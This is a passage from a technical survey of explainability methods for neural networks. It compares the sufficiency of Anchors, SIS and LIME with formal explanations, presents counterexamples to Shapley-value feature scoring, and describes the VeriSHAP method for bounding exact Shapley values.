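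*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested Anchors on images with a more realistic weighting. It measured precision with a statistical model of handwritten digits, which generates plausible values for the freed pixels. In distinguishing 3s from 5s, Anchors had a precision target of 0.95 but averaged only 0.66 over 50 test images. Equal weighting of unrealistic inputs cannot explain this gap, although Anchors may still have met its target on the altered images it generates itself.

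### Tests on image networks

Bassan and colleagues checked heuristic explanations from Anchors and SIS on the three image networks they used to test merging units. SIS, which Brandon Carter and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a small set of features that keeps the network confident while all the others are masked. The table shows how many of the sets the verifier could prove sufficient and the average time to compute each set, over 100 images per task.

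| Method | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Deletion with merged units | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The radius was at most 1 per cent of the brightness range, so none of these failures depends on absurd inputs far from the original.

Some of these failures may be due to the verifier, though, because CORA's bounds can be too loose to prove that a sufficient set is sufficient. The formal explanations of digits contained more than 150 pixels on average even at this tiny radius, which suggests that many queries may have ended undecided. The table shows how many heuristic sets were proven sufficient, but it probably overstates how many are insufficient.

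Bassan and colleagues also used the sign data to test whether explanations point to the right part of the picture. On average, 93 per cent of the pixels in their explanations lay inside the annotated area of the sign, compared with 60 per cent for Anchors. They count this in favour of their method, but overlap with the sign measures agreement with human expectations, not faithfulness to the network. If a network relies on the background, a correct explanation has to include it.

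Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, examine networks that are unusually easy to interpret. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Users normally interpret such a model by sampling each fᵢ at many points and plotting it. The plots can mislead because the samples may miss the lowest point. For example, a component that outputs 1 everywhere except for a narrow dip to −1 between 0.53 and 0.57 looks constant when sampled at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Three ReLUs are enough to create such a dip. In an example based on credit data, the plots could lead a user to think that feature 1 alone guarantees a positive output, although small changes to either of two other features can flip the output.

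For these models, a suitable score does identify a smallest explanation. The method uses a verifier to measure how far each component can lower the total, then frees the features with the smallest drops first, as FAME does with two classes. This gives a smallest explanation because the components' drops add up exactly, unlike the separate effects of features 2 and 3 in the example network.

### Size and time on the same models

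This table directly compares explanation size and time for the boosted-tree experiment. The minimal explanations come from repairing or reducing the Anchors rules, and the times are average seconds per record.

| Dataset | Anchors: features | Minimal: features | Smallest: features | Anchors: time | Check: time | Repair: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
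| Lending | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Recidivism | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Compas | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| German | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 8.26 |

Anchors rules are shorter than minimal explanations on every dataset, but most are shorter because they leave out features the guarantee requires. However, the longest Anchors rule on the German data contained all 21 features, while the longest minimal explanation had 15. LIME's sets cannot be compared by size because LIME was given the size in advance.

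Ignatiev and colleagues say their tool's running times are generally comparable to those of LIME and Anchors. That is fair for the first four datasets, where a repair took at most 2.3 times as long as Anchors. On the German data, a repair took 21 times as long as Anchors, and finding a smallest explanation took 63 seconds.

The difference in time is much larger for neural networks. On the networks tested by Bassan and colleagues, the formal method took about 220 times as long as Anchors for digits, 1,000 times as long for photographs and 73,000 times as long for traffic signs. But another heuristic, SIS, took more than twice as long as the formal method for digits. Anchors took an average of 454 seconds per digit in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, compared with 0.56 seconds in the tests by Bassan and colleagues. Differences like this can come from settings, such as whether the method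 treats single pixels or whole patches as features.

Explanation sizes cannot be compared directly on these image networks, because Bassan and colleagues report only the time and the share of sets that are sufficient for Anchors and SIS. None of these studies tests gradient saliency, which would first need a rule for how many of the top-ranked pixels to select.

Checking a heuristic set takes far less time than computing a minimal one. With 90 per cent of the units in place, a query on the digit network took 0.25 seconds on average. A user could run Anchors and check the result in about a second. For one digit in four, this would give a provably sufficient set without a two-minute wait. The set might contain unnecessary pixels, but to remove them the deletion algorithm would have to test only the pixels in the set. If the check failed, repairing the set would take about as long as starting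 from scratch.

Attribution scores can also guide a formal search, as LIME did for Bassan and Katz, but the gain depends on the score. When Bassan and colleagues tested traversal orders on images of digits, ordering pixels by Shapley values, another kind of attribution score, gave explanations averaging 176 pixels. These were smaller than the explanations from the normal image order but larger than those from the sensitivity order. All three orders took between 90 and 98 seconds per image.

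### How far the defence of attribution methods reaches

The objection that sufficiency is the wrong test for attribution methods is largely right for gradient saliency. The gradient (2, 0, 0) correctly shows that small changes to features 2 and 3 have no effect at (1, 1, 1). Within any radius below 0.8, fixing feature 1 is even sufficient. The error comes from reading a zero as "this feature never matters", when the gradient measures only the effect of small changes.

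Scores that measure average influence also contain information that a sufficient set lacks. LIME's weights of 2 and 0.5 show that feature 1 affects the score more than feature 2, while the explanation {1, 2} doesn't rank them. A low pass rate for LIME or SHAP is therefore evidence against using the top few features as a complete reason for the decision, but not evidence that the scores are wrong.

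The reply is weaker for Anchors and SIS, since both look for features that are enough to keep the class. Anchors also gives a number with its rule, and users may reasonably expect that number to hold for the inputs they care about. In the counting study, it did not hold even near the given input when all combinations had equal weight. Ignatiev concedes that his negative results assume explanations should hold over the entire feature space, and notes that a formal method can also use a restricted space. A heuristic method's failure would be harder to dismiss if it and the formal method used the same restricted space.

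The defence also does not cover someone who relies on a feature's absence from an explanation. If a lender's explanation omits age, an applicant may conclude that age made no difference. But age can have a low average influence, or be missing from a rule that has a few exceptions, and still affect that applicant's result. Biradar and colleagues showed, using race and gender, that a model can be deliberately built so that LIME and SHAP miss a decisive feature.

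Scale is the strongest practical argument for attribution methods. LIME and Anchors need only the model's outputs, and gradient saliency needs one backward pass, so all three can run on networks far larger than any verifier can handle. The formal methods described so far handle networks of up to about 230,000 ReLUs, and only if the networks were trained to be easy to verify. They also need the network's weights, which a company may not disclose.

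On a larger network, nobody can prove that a heuristic set is sufficient, but a search can still show that one is not. The search changes only the freed features and needs to find just one input that the network assigns to another class, which running the network confirms. If it finds none, the set may be sufficient or the search may have missed a counterexample.

Ignatiev conjectures that methods that treat the model as a black box always risk giving incorrect explanations. This must be true for continuous features, because any finite number of runs leaves gaps in which the class could change. The explanations may still usually be correct. On the lending data, 97 per cent of the Anchors rules were both sufficient and minimal, although establishing this required a solver with access to the model.

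## Can Shapley values mislead where a proof does not?

SHAP failed most of the formal checks on boosted trees, possibly because it only estimates Shapley values, which usually take too long to compute exactly. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that even the exact values can mislead.

### Dividing a decision among its features

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a team's payoff among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in payoff on joining. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the payoff of the set S and there are n members, member i receives

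φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S without i

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, treats the features as the members and the model's output as the payoff. A network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling in the features outside S. Boetius and colleagues use the two common rules. One takes the missing values from a background dataset and averages the outputs. The other replaces them with a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average input.

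For the example network at (1, 1, 1), let the payoff be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and set missing features to 0. As features are added one at a time, the class becomes "yes" once feature 1 and either of the others are present. Feature 1 completes such a pair in four of the six possible orders, and features 2 and 3 do so in one order each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This agrees with the formal analysis, in which feature 1 is necessary and the other two can replace each other.

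Other payoffs give different values for the same decision:

| Payoff | Missing features | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | set to 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Class | uniformly random | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Score g | set to 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Class | set to (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, features 2 and 3 already equal their baseline values, so adding them to a coalition doesn't change the output. Their Shapley values are therefore zero, although each feature belongs to an abductive explanation.

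The agreement in the first row depends on the baseline. The network is monotonic, so 0 is the worst value a missing feature can take, and the payoff is 1 exactly when the features in S form a sufficient set. Most networks have no single baseline that is worst for every set of features.

### The case against Shapley values

The critics' argument, which Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, first set out, rests on three premises:

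- An irrelevant feature plays no role in the decision, since it is in no abductive or contrastive explanation.
- An importance score should be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an earlier paper on Shapley values that promises a contribution of 0 to any feature without influence.
- For some classifiers, exact Shapley values break this rule.

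They conclude that Shapley values are an unsound basis for scoring features.

The third premise is a mathematical claim, so one example is enough to prove it. The clearest comes from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). The classifier has four features with values 0 or 1. It returns class 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1, and class 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs are enough to compute it:

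f = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + 2·x4 − 3) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + 2·x4 − 4)

At (1, 1, 1, 1), the first three features are all 1, so the class is 0. Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 guarantees this class whatever feature 4 is. Changing any one of them alone to 0 flips the decision, so all three are necessary, {1, 2, 3} is the only abductive explanation, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, the payoff is the average class when the missing features are 0 or 1 with equal chance. By symmetry, feature 4's contribution depends only on how many of the first three features have already joined:

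| Features 1 to 3 already fixed | Average class, feature 4 free | Average class, feature 4 fixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows have equal weight in the formula because feature 4 is equally likely to join first, second, third or last. Its Shapley value is the average gain, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four features' values must add up to −3/16, the change from the average class with nothing fixed (3/16) to the actual class (0). This leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each of the other features. The only irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score, in both signed and absolute value.

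Setting missing features to 0 does not help, because feature 4 then scores 1/4 and the others −1/12 each. Adding features makes the gap wider. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the same construction works for four or more features. With ten, the irrelevant feature scores about 0.099 and each of the nine necessary ones scores −0.012.

A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of exactly zero. One of their classifiers returns x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 if x1 is 0. At (1, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so feature 1 is relevant. Fixing feature 1 raises the average output by 1/4 if only feature 2 is already fixed, lowers it by 1/4 if only feature 3 is, and otherwise has no effect. The gain and the loss have equal weight in the Shapley value, so they cancel.

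### How common are such cases?

Huang and Marques-Silva found the first cases by enumerating the 256 Boolean functions of three variables and the 65,536 of four, and checking every input. They also examined particular functions with up to ten variables and circuits built from decision trees for six public datasets. They describe the problems as "not at all uncommon". *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds a small decision tree with four features, in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. None of these searches covered trained neural networks.

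The later proofs show that such functions exist at larger sizes but not that they are common. For ten features, at least 2²⁴⁷ − 1 functions are proven to score an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, which is a negligible share of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions in total. The bounds are loose, and the true share may be far higher. Huang and Marques-Silva leave the distribution of these cases to future work. Even if their share of all Boolean functions were known, it would be weak evidence of how often they occur among the functions that training produces.

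### Which premise do the replies deny?

One reply accepts all three premises but denies that they count against the Shapley value itself. Marques-Silva now takes this view. In his 2026 paper he locates the flaw in the payoff and describes a different one:

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and 0 otherwise

He compares it to the games researchers have used since the 1950s to measure voting power. In the four-feature counterexample, the payoff is 1 only when features 1, 2 and 3 are all included, so they score 1/3 each and feature 4 scores 0. The example network's values stay at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

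With this payoff, relevant features always get a positive score and irrelevant features always get 0. Sufficiency is monotone, so no contribution is negative. If feature i belongs to an abductive explanation A, adding i to the rest of A raises the payoff from 0 to 1, so i has a positive score. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its score is 0.

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a corrected score could be computed quickly. For one class of Boolean circuits, a fast algorithm exists for the usual Shapley values, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero only for irrelevant features would settle that question, so no fast algorithm for such a score can exist unless P = NP. For a neural network, computing even a single value of the new payoff takes a verifier query. Marques-Silva points to practical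 tools that instead test sufficiency on samples of the model's behaviour, but this gives up the guarantee.

The corrected payoff also discards information. If feature 1 of the example network is fixed and the other features are uniformly random, the output stays "yes" with probability 0.92, yet the payoff of {1} is 0, the same as for the empty set.

Another reply is that irrelevant features need not score zero, because relevance and average influence are different quantities. In the counterexample, fixing feature 4 at 1 doubles the average class from 3/16 to 3/8, which a score of 0 would hide. If feature 4 were 0, the class would be 0 whatever the other features were. Its actual value of 1 makes class 1 possible, and its positive score reflects this.

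On this reading, Shapley values also satisfy the property that the critics cite, which is that a feature gets zero if it never changes the payoff, whatever else is fixed. Feature 4 does change the payoff, so the property doesn't require its value to be zero. Shapley values measure influence as a shift in the average output over many inputs, while the critics use "influence" to mean a role in guaranteeing or flipping this one decision.

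*Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects a defence based on the sign of the score, because the irrelevant feature in its decision tree plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. That is correct for the decision being explained, but it does not show that the average is wrong. The defence therefore rebuts the claim that the score is false, but not the warning about how people use it. If someone wants to reverse the decision at (1, 1, 1, 1) and starts with the highest-scoring feature, changing that feature alone will not reverse it.

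### Guaranteed bounds on exact values

SHAP normally estimates Shapley values, whichever payoff is used. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's ranking of features with the exact ranking on 3,200 inputs with 6 to 10 features. The rankings matched completely on only 113 inputs (3.5 per cent). Small errors can swap features with nearly equal values, so this count alone doesn't show how serious the mistakes were.

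Boetius and colleagues remove the estimation error with Verified SHAP, or VeriSHAP, which uses bound propagation to enclose each exact value between guaranteed lower and upper bounds. Direct computation requires evaluating all 2ⁿ sets S. VeriSHAP instead groups the sets into branches. Each branch specifies some features that S must include and some that it must exclude, and leaves the rest open. Bound propagation then computes bounds on the contribution of feature i that hold for every set in the branch. It lets each open feature vary continuously between its missing value and its given value, which covers both the sets that exclude the feature and those that include it.

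The total Shapley weight of a branch has a simple formula. If the branch decides s features and includes r of them, its weight is

1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r))

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features from s. Multiplying each branch's bounds by its weight and adding the results gives bounds on φᵢ. If they are too wide, the method splits a branch by including an open feature in one half and excluding it in the other.

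With the score g as the payoff and 0 as the baseline, linear bounds reduce feature 2's contribution in the example network to 1 − x3. This lies between 0 and 1, so φ₂ does too. Splitting on feature 3 creates two branches, each with weight 1/2. The contribution is exactly 1 without feature 3 and 0 with it, so φ₂ = 1/2. Feature 1 cancels out of the calculation, so the method never needs to split on it.

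In the worst case, the splitting continues until every branch contains a single set. The method saves time when the network is linear or nearly linear over large branches. The full algorithm bounds v(S) instead of individual contributions, so all features can share the same branches.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that evaluates every set. The table gives median times over ten inputs per dataset, with a background dataset of 100 samples and a limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means that the distance from every exact value to the middle of its bounds is at most 10 per cent of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

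| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
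| Steel faults | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Simple enumeration was faster than VeriSHAP up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact scores for up to 25 features. The sonar bounds took only 13 seconds to compute, but they may be too wide to determine even the signs of many scores, because 60 features share the output and many scores are probably well below 10 per cent of it. In a separate run on one sonar input, the margin had narrowed to 1.13 per cent after 400 seconds.

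The number of hidden units is a poor guide to how hard the computation is. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP produced no tight bounds, although the network for one of them had only eight hidden units. For one mushroom record, the computation time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters as the hidden layer grew to 32,768 units. Boetius and colleagues think these networks probably have similar decision boundaries, so the result may not carry over to networks that have to be large. Smooth activation functions can also slow the method. Replacing the eight ReLUs in the mushroom network with tanh units raised the time to compute exact values from 25 to 670 seconds.

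VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values for a convolutional network's output on one handwritten digit in 34 seconds. The image was divided into 64 patches, and missing patches were set to zero. There were 2⁶⁴ possible sets of patches, but the bounds showed that the output was constant across many of them, which made the exact computation possible.

A single run of an estimator such as KernelSHAP is much faster, but it doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating it 100 times to see how much the estimates vary took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, and the largest errors were still greater than VeriSHAP's. Exact values also allow a fairer comparison of estimators. LeverageSHAP, a newer estimator, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the accuracy of another, TreeMSR, varied widely between datasets.

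VeriSHAP proves that a score is the Shapley value of the chosen payoff, not that the score measures relevance. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the critics and say they do not aim to defend SHAP's foundations. VeriSHAP would prove that feature 4 scores exactly 11/64 in the two-ReLU network above, with all 16 possible inputs as background data. Proving that feature 4 is irrelevant takes four ordinary verifier queries. One shows that {1, 2, 3} is sufficient, and the other three show that each feature in that set can flip the decision alone.
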